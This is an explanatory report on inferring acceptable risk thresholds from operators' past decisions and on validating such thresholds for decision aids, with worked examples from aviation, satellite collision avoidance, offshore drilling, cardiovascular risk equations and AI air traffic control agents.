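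Otway and Cohen also doubted the assumptions behind the curves, so better data might not be enough to fix them. They argued that attitudes change, and that people act on the risk they perceive, often with poor information, rather than the actual risk recorded in statistics. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relation to the benefits. If their answers are sincere, people can live with a risk for years without finding it acceptable.

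A defender of Starr can reply that survey respondents don't bear the consequences of their answers. Someone can call for safer cars without having to pay for one, and the pilots who descended below their own stated minimums show how far answers can be from behaviour. Otway and Cohen grant that real decisions have an advantage here, because people do bear their consequences. They also point out that later readers often dropped the caveats Starr attached to the curves. But the weakness of surveys doesn't show that current practice is right. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

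Trial and error leads to a good balance only if the people deciding know the risk, have decent alternatives, suffer from their own errors and see enough errors to learn from. So the fact that pilots make the same kind of decision hundreds of times is not enough to show that the risks they take are acceptable.

### Ship captains who didn't know the risk

*Exploring safety critical decision-making* (Størseth, Rosness and Guttormsen, 2010) describes a 1987 study in which the psychologists Wagenaar and Groeneweg examined 57 accidents at sea. Very few of the accidents resulted from deliberate risk-taking by the people closest to the danger. Most of the captains did not know they were running a risk and were taken completely by surprise.

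Suppose a captain sails through a strait believing that the risk of running aground is 0.5%, when it is actually 5%. An analyst who uses the true risk will conclude that the captain considers running aground less than 19 times as bad as a needless detour. Using the risk the captain believed, the analyst could conclude only that the captain considers it less than 199 times as bad. If the danger never occurred to the captain, the analyst can't infer from the decision how the captain would have weighed it.

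The study covers only accidents, so it can't show how often captains in general know the risks they run. Captains who recognise a danger probably take precautions and have fewer accidents, and a captain who has just lost a ship has good reason to say the danger was a surprise. Even so, an aid should be most useful when operators have overlooked something, which is when their behaviour is the worst guide to acceptable risk.

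### Poor alternatives and harm to other people

People accept options rather than risks, as Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argue in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*. Suppose an airline loads little spare fuel, so a pilot can either cross the edge of a storm at a 2% risk or make a detour and face a 3% risk of running short. The pilot crosses the storm, but would make the detour if the airline loaded more fuel. The 2% risk the pilot took therefore partly reflects the airline's fuel policy, which the pilot may never have agreed with.

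Otway and Cohen found a hint of this problem in coal mining, where larger mines generally paid more although smaller ones had higher accident rates. If miners had been free to trade safety against wages, we would expect the more dangerous mines to pay more, other things being equal, but many miners may have had no other job nearby.

Operators may also ignore harm to others. If moving a satellite costs 1 unit and losing it costs 10,000, the cost formula gives a threshold of 1 in 10,000. But if debris from the collision would also do 40,000 units of damage to other companies' satellites, the threshold should be 1 in 50,000. Even with perfect information and a free choice, the operator could accept a risk five times too high. Liability rules could make the operator bear more of the damage, but only if someone could trace the debris to that operator.

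### What a long run without accidents shows

Suppose each exposure to a hazard has the same risk *p* of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of *n* exposures without an accident is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Exposures without an accident | 95% upper bound on the risk of each |
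|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A pilot who has crossed 1,000 storms without harm could still face a risk of about 0.3% on each crossing, though the pilot may feel sure that such crossings are safe. If the acceptable risk is 0.01%, that is 30 times too high. Suppose the pilot initially thought that a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 0.01% were equally likely. After the 1,000 crossings, Bayes' rule still gives a 29% chance that the risk is 0.1%.

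Experience can also mislead a whole profession. If each crossing carries a 0.1% risk of an accident, about 37 of every 100 pilots will complete 1,000 crossings without one. Some of the other 63 may stop flying, which would leave a disproportionate number of lucky pilots among the most experienced, whose decisions make up most of the records.

Pooling many pilots' flights gives a much tighter bound on accident risk, but only if the flights are alike. Suppose pilots passed 20 miles from a storm on 900 flights and 10 miles from one on another 100, all without an accident. The upper bound for the closer distance is 3%, and the 900 flights at the safer distance don't lower it.

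### How much collision risk does a common threshold remove?

Satellite operators' thresholds vary widely, but Lewis and Skelton say people commonly see the usual threshold, a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, as a sensible balance between safety and disruption to the mission. By Starr's reasoning, the wide use of this threshold would suggest that the remaining risk is acceptable.

COMSPOC, a company that specialises in tracking objects in orbit, estimated how much risk remains and presented the results at a conference in Madrid in April 2026. SpaceNews' *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* reports these reductions in collision risk in low orbit:

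| Tracking data | Moving at 1 in 10,000 | Moving at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 7% | 75% |
| Ten times more accurate | about 75% | 92% |

With current data, the usual threshold leaves 93% of the risk in place. The stricter threshold would remove far more, but it produces so many alerts that few operators apart from SpaceX use it.

So much risk remains because, as one of the six satellite analysts allowed for, uncertain positions can make the calculated probability look low. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, give a formula for the share of direct hits that a threshold would catch. Let *T* be the threshold, *R* the combined radius of the two objects, and *s* the standard deviation of the error in the predicted miss distance, taken here as equal in both directions. When *R* is small compared with *s*, the share is about

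$$1-\frac{2Ts^2}{R^2}$$

or zero if this is negative. With a combined radius of 10 metres, the results are:

| Position error (*s*) | Threshold (*T*) | Direct hits caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |
| 500 m | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 100 m | 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% |

In the first row, the calculated probability cannot exceed 1 in 20,000, even if the predicted miss distance is zero, so the operator never moves. COMSPOC got about 75% in two different ways because the formula squares the error, so tracking that is ten times more accurate has the same effect as a threshold 100 times stricter.

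Other estimates for the 1 in 10,000 threshold are much higher than 7%. Morris and colleagues, from NASA and the Aerospace Corporation, used collision warnings from between 2021 and 2024 to estimate that the threshold would catch 71% of collisions with tracked objects for the Earth-observing satellite Terra, 70% for the weather satellite NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. In *Risk reduction and collision risk thresholds for missions operated at ESA*, Merz, Bastida Virgili and Braun modelled a large satellite at about 600 km. The threshold removed 95% of the risk if the tracking data was two days old at the time of closest approach, and more than 98% if it was half a day old. In another example with less accurate data, removing half the risk required an impractical number of manoeuvres.

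These studies cover particular spacecraft and assume different data, so they don't directly contradict COMSPOC, which modelled a wider population of objects. Kratos' *The growing gap between orbital data collection and data confidence* describes COMSPOC's figure as applying to operators who rely on free public tracking data. COMSPOC also has a commercial interest in concluding that operators need better data. But the 39% for Fermi is low too, and together the estimates suggest that operators who use the same threshold can accept very different amounts of risk.

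The threshold may still be right despite the 7%. If the remaining risk is spread thinly over many encounters, each encounter may carry too little risk to justify a manoeuvre under the cost formula. This argument holds only if the probabilities are calibrated, and Morris and colleagues doubt that the standard calculation makes them so. It treats every possible miss distance and direction as equally likely before any measurement, which may not match how often close passes happen. For Terra, adding up the calculated probabilities suggested that manoeuvres would remove 91% of the risk, but the threshold would actually catch 71% of collisions.

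It is also doubtful that operators chose to accept the remaining risk. Merz and colleagues call a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a "quasi-standard" that operators presumably often apply without scrutiny. In *The confidence deficit in space*, Oltrogge, COMSPOC's chief scientist, blames the information that operators receive rather than the operators. Collisions are rare enough that few operators would have discovered the problem from experience. The European Space Agency's operations centre instead typically starts with the aim of removing 90% of the collision risk, then looks for a threshold that achieves this for the particular satellite.

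### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

Operators can also move towards danger gradually. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in the 1990s that people at work tend to move towards the boundary of acceptable risk because managers press for efficiency and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. People may not see how close they are to that boundary until an accident happens.

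Suppose pilots start by passing 20 miles from storms and, after each season without an accident, pass 10% closer. After ten seasons they pass at about 7 miles, although nobody ever decided that 7 miles was acceptable. Meanwhile, the airline may cut its spare fuel because pilots seldom make long detours any more. Each change might be safe on its own but dangerous when combined with the other. Rasmussen thought this was a particular problem in complex systems, where people improve their own part of the work without knowing how their decisions interact.

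Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, described a related process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any such damage. The shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, they followed the official procedures for reviewing risks and did not knowingly break the safety rules, but each decision to accept some damage made the next one easier. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and the 24 safe flights before it were compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of losing the shuttle as high as 12% per flight.

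A threshold can look very reliable even when the practice it was inferred from is drifting. Suppose pilots used to turn away farther out, but all the pilots this season turn away at about 7 miles. The logistic model for this season will show high consistency and a narrow interval. Comparing distances across seasons would reveal the change but not whether it is dangerous, because better radar might let pilots pass closer at the same risk. An analyst should therefore check whether the estimated risk at which pilots turn away has risen as the distance has fallen.

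### Departures from rules that reflect knowledge

An operator who breaks a rule may know something that the rule leaves out, so a violation isn't always a sign of drift. Størseth and colleagues studied a case on a drilling rig off Norway. The rules required the crew to disconnect the riser, the pipe between the rig and the well, if waves exceeded 6 metres. Disconnecting takes a few minutes after several hours of preparation, but reconnecting takes several days. When a short, sharp storm approached, the rig manager prepared to disconnect but decided not to, even though the crew recorded two heaves above the limit. The manager expected the worst of the storm to pass quickly and judged that the equipment was strong enough, and it held.

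The wave limit did not depend on how long a storm would last or on whether the well had reached oil or gas under pressure. This well had not yet reached any, so a blowout was not a concern. When 15 of the company's staff discussed the case at a workshop, several said that wave height should never be considered alone. They also found it hard to say whether the rule required disconnection after the first heave above 6 metres, just before one, or whenever the manager expected one. An analyst counting breaches would have the same difficulty.

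But the rule also reflected knowledge of the site. It was stricter than the limit for the same rig elsewhere because it came from an analysis of the moorings there, which safety staff explained to their colleagues at the workshop. None of the participants fully understood the incident at the start, and several were surprised by how serious the possible consequences were. One group put the company's loss from a torn riser at 600 million Norwegian kroner before insurance, and both groups listed injuries to the crew as a possible consequence. The good outcome is almost no evidence that the manager was right, since after a single storm without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of an accident is still 95%. The workshop groups also worried that an uneventful breach could teach staff to disregard procedures. Even a justified breach could therefore lead to a gradual move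 away from procedures.

Some organisations allow departures from procedure but require a written reason. Green, McNaught and Saddington (2022), in *Engineering maintenance decision-making with unsupported judgement under operational constraints*, quote British military aviation rules that let an authorised person postpone maintenance or deviate from technical instructions when operations demand it. That person must assess the risk and document what reduces it. They warn that judgements made under time pressure often lack any supporting analysis and can expose many people to more risk than anyone intended. But Nguyen (2001), in *The derivation and application of risk tolerability criteria*, found that informal safety decisions were common at the European Space Agency's research centre partly because the formal methods were inadequate, so a missing explanation doesn't prove carelessness.

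Written reasons let an analyst test whether departures from a rule reflect knowledge or pressure. Suppose pilots say they pass closer than 20 miles only when a storm is shrinking. If they do so on 30% of flights near shrinking storms and 5% near growing ones, the record supports their explanation. If the rate is the same for both kinds of storm but doubles when a flight is late, schedule pressure is a better explanation. Even if the pilots are right about shrinking storms, the designer should add storm growth to the aid's risk estimate rather than raise the threshold, which would also permit flights close to the growing storms that the pilots avoid.

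## How should a learned threshold be checked before an aid uses it?

A threshold that predicts operators' choices well may still be unsafe. Suppose pilots overlook the danger of a certain kind of storm and fly into it nine times out of ten, although it harms 8% of the aircraft that enter it. An aid that predicts these pilots' choices accurately will repeat their mistake.

Measuring an aid by its agreement with operators also treats every disagreement as equally serious. Suppose a detour does 1 unit of harm and flying through a dangerous storm does 20, so the risk threshold for a detour is 5%. Over 10,000 flights, one aid disagrees with good pilots 200 times, always by advising a detour around a harmless storm. Another disagrees only 50 times, always by giving no warning when the risk was 40%. The second aid agrees with the pilots more often (99.5% against 98%), but its errors would do more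 harm if pilots followed the advice. The first aid's errors would add 200 units of harm, while the second's would add an expected 350, which is 400 from the storms minus 50 for the detours avoided.

A designer has to compare the threshold with harm as well as with behaviour. The designer should check the risk estimate first, because an error there makes every later check unreliable.

### Calibration near the threshold

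A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong at the threshold where the aid switches. To check a 5% threshold, the analyst can count how many of the flights that the model rates at about 5% ended in harm. If 50 of 1,000 did, the 95% interval for the true risk runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. A 1% threshold needs about five times as many flights for the same relative precision.

Protective actions can distort this check. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compares the older pooled cohort equations with the newer PREVENT equations, both used in America to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Across all patients, the older equations overestimated the risk. But among patients who did not take statins, drugs that help prevent heart attacks, the older equations were close to the observed risk in most groups and the newer ones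 underestimated it. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the risk without it, so a check on all patients could favour the wrong equations. Untreated patients may also differ from the rest in other ways, which could bias a check on them alone.

### Moving a threshold to a new risk scale

Suppose an airline installs a new model that reports twice the risk for the same storms. If the designer leaves the threshold at 2%, the aid will act at a risk the old model would have reported as 1%. The threshold must rise to 4% to keep the aid's behaviour the same. If the new model is the calibrated one, pilots who switched when the old model reported 2% were accepting risks of up to 4%.

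American heart medicine recently changed its equations for estimating cardiovascular risk. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, applied the old and new equations to 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville. The average estimated risk was 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with the new ones. Doctors had been recommending statins at a threshold of 7.5%. With that threshold unchanged, the number of eligible patients among those not yet on statins fell by 78%, from 9,541 to 2,079.

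Lowering the threshold to 3% raised the number of eligible patients to 27.5% above its original level. Eligibility rose by 54% among women, 5% among men and 33% among White patients, but fell by 5% among Black patients. No single threshold could reproduce the old decisions, because the new equations had not reduced everyone's estimated risk by the same factor.

The 2026 American guideline adopted the new equations and lowered the threshold to 5% at the same time. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, found that among 6,098 people in a long-running study, the share with a statin recommendation fell only from 55.2% to 50.4%. Only 50% to 64% of the events the old equations predicted had actually occurred, so an old estimate of 7.5% meant a real risk of roughly 3.8% to 4.8%, close to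 the new threshold. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* reports that the old equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, which would put the real risk at 4.2% to 5.4%.

If the new model also uses new information, the designer should run it on the old records and estimate the threshold again, rather than just rescale the old estimate. In the earlier example, a pilot who could see storm growth had a threshold of 3%, but appeared to switch at 2% because the analyst's model rated all the storms at 2%. A model that included growth would rate the two kinds of storm at 0.5% and 3.5%.

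### Operators, sites and seasons left out of the data

Analysts often test a model on a random sample of decisions left out of the fitting. This makes the model look too good, because the sample contains the same pilots and even the same storms as the data used to fit it. A harder test leaves out a whole airline, airport or season.

The analyst should also check how much the threshold changes when parts of the data are left out. Suppose it is 2% for the full record and stays between 1.8% and 2.2% when any one airport is removed, but rises to 3.5% when the winter flights are removed. The designer then needs to know what is different about winter before using 2% in July. Prediction scores can hide such differences. The MIT departure model, for example, ranked low-altitude encounters well but underestimated how often pilots would deviate.

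### Outcomes and decision curves

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, derives two simple tests that use outcomes. Following a model's advice is better than never acting if the rate of harm among cases above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and better than always acting if the rate among cases below is lower than the threshold. For the cases above, the analyst needs to know what would have happened without the protective action.

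*Decision curve analysis* extends these tests to a range of thresholds. It uses a measure called *net benefit*, which gives credit for hits and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{hits}}{n}-\frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases and *c* is the threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, so each needless biopsy offsets a quarter of the benefit of detecting one cancer.

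The earlier storm-warning system gave 90 hits and 495 false alarms in 10,000 storms, of which 100 were dangerous. Its net benefit, per 10,000 storms, depends on the pilot's threshold:

| Pilot's threshold | Follow the warnings | Always detour | Never detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 64 | −421 | 0 |
| 20% | −34 | −2,375 | 0 |

The risk is 0.11% without a warning and 15.4% with one, so the warnings are worth following for any threshold between those values. If the interval for the learned threshold runs from 2% to 8%, the designer can conclude that the warnings help even without knowing the exact threshold. For an aid that calculates a risk, the analyst recounts the hits and false alarms at each threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a prostate biopsy model that fails this test. It did worse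 than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

Decision curve analysis takes the threshold as an input, so it can't show which threshold is right or validate a learned one. The warnings score highest at 0.1% in the table only because a threshold that low gives false alarms almost no weight. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of the action.

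Crashes are too rare for these tests, so the analyst needs a substitute, such as severe turbulence. The substitute should lead to harm about equally often wherever the aid will operate. If severe turbulence injures someone once in 50 encounters when passengers are standing and once in 1,000 when they are seated, a 5% risk of severe turbulence means a 0.1% risk of injury with passengers standing and 0.005% with them seated.

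### Air traffic control agents and a professional standard

Experts can also judge an aid's decisions directly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, the British air traffic control company, to test two prototype agents. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths. Each agent ran three half-hour simulated exercises from a hidden test set. Instructors graded each run and explained their grades in writing, and a separate assessor used their reports to reach an overall judgement.

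Carvell and colleagues quote the assessor as noting that both agents had kept aircraft the required distance apart. The assessor still rated both unsatisfactory for safety in January 2025. By August, an improved version of Hawk was rated satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination, but not in safety.

Trainees must *ensure* separation, which means their instructions should keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and a pilot responds late or the wind changes. For example, a controller can clear an aircraft to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft crossing its path. An agent that lets it climb further because it predicts a safe gap may be right about the gap and still fail. The assessor found that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe clearance. A test that counted only breaches of the minimum distance would have missed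 all of these.

Expert grades are less precise than measured distances. When at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, the average rank correlation between their scores was only moderate, at 0.59. They agreed about as well on agents as on human trainees. The assessment did not cover radio communication or human factors. Expert grading would suit an aid with a learned threshold, since the assessor needs to see only what the aid does.

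### Sensitivity to unrecorded information

A threshold can pass the earlier checks and still be wrong because operators saw something that the record lacks. The analyst can't measure the missing information but can calculate how much it would affect the threshold. Suppose operators act in half of the cases that the model rates at 2%, and a sign missing from the record divides these cases into two equal groups. If one group is twice as risky as the other, the operators' threshold could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.7%. If it is eight times as risky, the range widens to between 0.4% and 3.6%.

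Information missing from an analyst's records can reveal roughly eightfold differences in risk. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues studied scans of calcium in the coronary arteries, which the new heart-risk equations do not include. Among people whom the equations rated below 3%, 0.9% of those with no calcium had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 7.0% of those with a lot of it. An analyst whose records omitted the scans could easily misjudge the risk threshold of a doctor who had seen them. If the aid's advice would change within the plausible range of thresholds, the designer needs better records or interviews with operators before choosing one.

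### How much a wrong model or threshold could cost

When these checks leave doubts about the risk model, a designer can calculate the worst case. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, measure *regret*, the expected loss from a decision compared with the best decision given the true risk. If a detour costs 1 and a storm costs 20, flying on at a true risk of 8% has an expected cost of 1.6, which is 0.6 more than the detour, so the regret is 0.6. At a true risk of 5.5%, the regret is 0.1. The worst case is the *maximum regret*, the largest average regret across the patterns of risk that the designer considers possible.

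If the risk model is correct and there is plenty of data, the threshold from the cost formula has a maximum regret of zero. If the model has the wrong form, another threshold may do better. Dominitz and Manski calculated maximum regret for four equally common groups of patients with a correct threshold of 50%, on a scale where 1 is the gap between perfect health and the worst outcome. A straight-line risk model had a maximum regret of 0.34 at the 50% threshold and 0.30 at 30% or 70%. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never fell from one group to the next, the same model's maximum regret at 50% was 0.08, so knowing more about the risks helped much more than moving the threshold.

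More worryingly for learned thresholds, a single threshold can work badly across groups with different losses. Dominitz and Manski considered four groups whose correct thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. Even with a perfect risk model, the best single threshold had a maximum regret of 0.28. Ignoring the model and giving everyone in a group the same treatment, based only on that group's losses, reduced it to 0.20. A common threshold for airliners, cargo aircraft and air ambulances could fail in the same way, although their correct thresholds probably differ less.

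The same concern applies to published thresholds. Dominitz and Manski criticise an American guideline that recommends preventive treatment when a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer reaches 1.7%, whatever her age or other illnesses. They found no explanation for the figure in the guideline's documentation.

Maximum regret is a very cautious criterion because it gives an implausible pattern of risks as much weight as a likely one. A designer who knows that few storms are dangerous should exclude patterns in which most are.

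### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some recent methods choose a threshold that keeps an error rate within a set limit. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, apply one such method, *Learn Then Test*, to software that makes quick yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message. Suppose the designer wants at most 5% of the messages let through to be harmful, and accepts a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. The designer tests candidate thresholds, starting with the strictest, on labelled messages that were not used to build the model.

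For each threshold, the designer counts the harmful messages that would get through and calculates the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true rate were 5%. With 1 harmful message in 100, that probability is 3.7%, so the threshold passes. With 2 in 100 it is 11.8%, so the threshold fails, even though 2% is well below the 5% budget. The designer stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

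Messoudi and Mansar tried this on six datasets with several models and budgets. When the method returned a usable threshold, the error rate on new test data exceeded the budget in 7.8% of settings, compared with 42% when they took the model's score at face value and 51.7% when they chose the threshold that looked best on the labelled data. However, the method certified no threshold in 129 of 282 settings. In those settings, the software must always take the cautious action, which for a storm aid would mean warning about every storm.

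A lower budget requires a longer record without harm, just as a tighter bound on accident risk does. With the same 10% chance of error, the designer needs at least 45 harmless cases below the threshold for a budget of 5%, and at least 23,025 for a budget of 1 in 10,000.

The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a new season, a new fleet or operators who adapt to the aid can invalidate it. It also requires knowing the true outcome for every labelled case below the threshold, including those in which the operator acted anyway.

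Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average risk. Suppose an aid stays silent about 900 storms with a risk of 0.1% and 100 with a risk of 5%. The average risk is 0.59%, which satisfies a budget of 1%, but a pilot whose threshold is 1% would want a warning about the 100 riskier storms. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, and the designer still has to choose the budget. If the designer bases it on operators' past error rates, all the doubts about copying operators' behaviour apply here too.

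### Three ways to use a learned threshold

A threshold that becomes the aid's setting needs to pass every check, because nothing else will limit the effect of an error. Using a threshold this way is easiest to defend for common, mild harms, such as light turbulence, because outcomes can quickly reveal a mistake. For rare disasters, the evidence from outcomes will usually be too weak to reveal one.

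The learned threshold is safer when used as a starting point within limits set by a rule. If a regulator requires the aid to act at a risk of 2% or lower and pilots' decisions imply 1.5%, the designer can use 1.5%, but if they imply 4%, the aid acts at 2%. The limit and the learned threshold must refer to the same risk scale, because otherwise the limit may not protect anyone.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* offers a formal way to judge an automated vehicle's possible paths against ranked rules, each with its own risk measure and threshold. A regulator could rank the rules, and a designer would then choose the measures and thresholds. Paths whose risk is within a rule's threshold count as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranked goals such as comfort can decide between them. If avoiding collisions ranks above comfort, a learned threshold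 for comfort could never override the limit on collisions.

A learned threshold needs the least evidence when it is used to find where rules and practice disagree, because people review the result before anything changes. Suppose doctors' decisions implied a threshold of about 1.7% for preventive breast cancer treatment at age 50 but 5% at age 75. Even if the 5% estimate were imprecise, the guideline writers would have a reason to ask whether one figure suits both ages. They might find that the doctors were right, or that the doctors were undertreating older women.

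### What standards and regulators ask for

Existing requirements mostly concern who sets a threshold and how good the risk estimate is. For satellites, ISO's 2026 standard requires operators to follow the thresholds their approving authority specifies, unless they have agreed stricter ones with another operator. They must use a validated method to calculate collision probability, obtain tracking data accurate enough for their thresholds, and document how they detect and assess collision risks. An avoidance manoeuvre should reduce the probability to a tenth of the threshold or less, so that a small error does not leave it just below the threshold.

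Hoessly notes that recent reporting guidelines for medical prediction models, including TRIPOD+AI, recommend or at least mention decision curve analysis. These guidelines cover what researchers should publish, not which software a hospital may use.

In British air traffic control, the law sets training objectives for human controllers. Carvell and colleagues based their test for agents on the 39 objectives that instructors assess in practical exercises. Passing the test would not license an agent to control real aircraft, and the researchers plan to discuss a formal approval process with the regulator.

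None of these requirements is specific to thresholds inferred from behaviour. To apply ISO's documentation rule to such a threshold, an operator would need to record which version of the risk model the analyst used, whose decisions the data contained and what warnings those people had seen. Without this record, nobody could tell whether the threshold still applied after a change of model, staff or warning system.
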